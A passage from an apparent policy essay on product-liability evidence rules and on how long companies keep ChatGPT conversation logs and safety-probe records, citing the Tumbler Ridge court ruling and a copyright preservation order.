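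The rules on evidence may matter more than the definition of a defect. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over millions of raw activations wouldn't be enough. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

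These rules reduce the advantage a developer gains from knowing little about its probe. A developer that keeps no test results has none to disclose, but it will struggle to rebut a presumption that its probe was defective.

### Keep the logs or delete them?

The Tumbler Ridge cases show how valuable logs can be and what they can expose. On December 3, 2026, a judge ordered that the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be released on December 8, with narrow redactions and a temporary exception for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to keep them sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act. The judge found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. She noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted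 a privacy interest and that the province opposed the sealing.

The public has an unusually strong interest in these conversations. But the ruling also means users can't assume the Stored Communications Act will keep their chats out of a public court file. If a company stores scores and reviewers' notes with the chats, lawyers will ask for those too.

Deleting everything quickly would protect users from this, but it would also protect the company. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account about eight months before the attack. If it had deleted all records of the decision after 30 days, or even after the six months that the EU's AI Act sets as a minimum for some logs, the families would have had much less evidence of what its staff knew.

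Keeping everything is no better. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The order lasted until September, and millions of people who had nothing to do with the dispute lost control over their conversations.

Companies can avoid much of the conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy by separating records about the monitor from records about people. An investigator needs to know which probe was running, its threshold, when it was offline, how many activations it dropped, and who changed its settings. None of this has to identify a user, so a company can keep it long after deployment. Ten years is a sensible period, because the Product Liability Directive generally allows claims for up to ten years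 after a product goes on the market.

A company can delete the conversation behind an ordinary flag once any appeal is over, but it should keep records of serious decisions. If a reviewer recommends calling the police and a manager refuses, for example, the company should keep the conversation, the recommendation and the reason for refusing it, and let very few people open them. The GDPR allows a company to keep data it needs for legal claims, even if the person asks for deletion, but not to keep everyone's conversations in case somebody sues.

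After an incident, the company should immediately stop deleting relevant records and preserve the model version involved, so that investigators can find out whether a working probe would have raised a flag.
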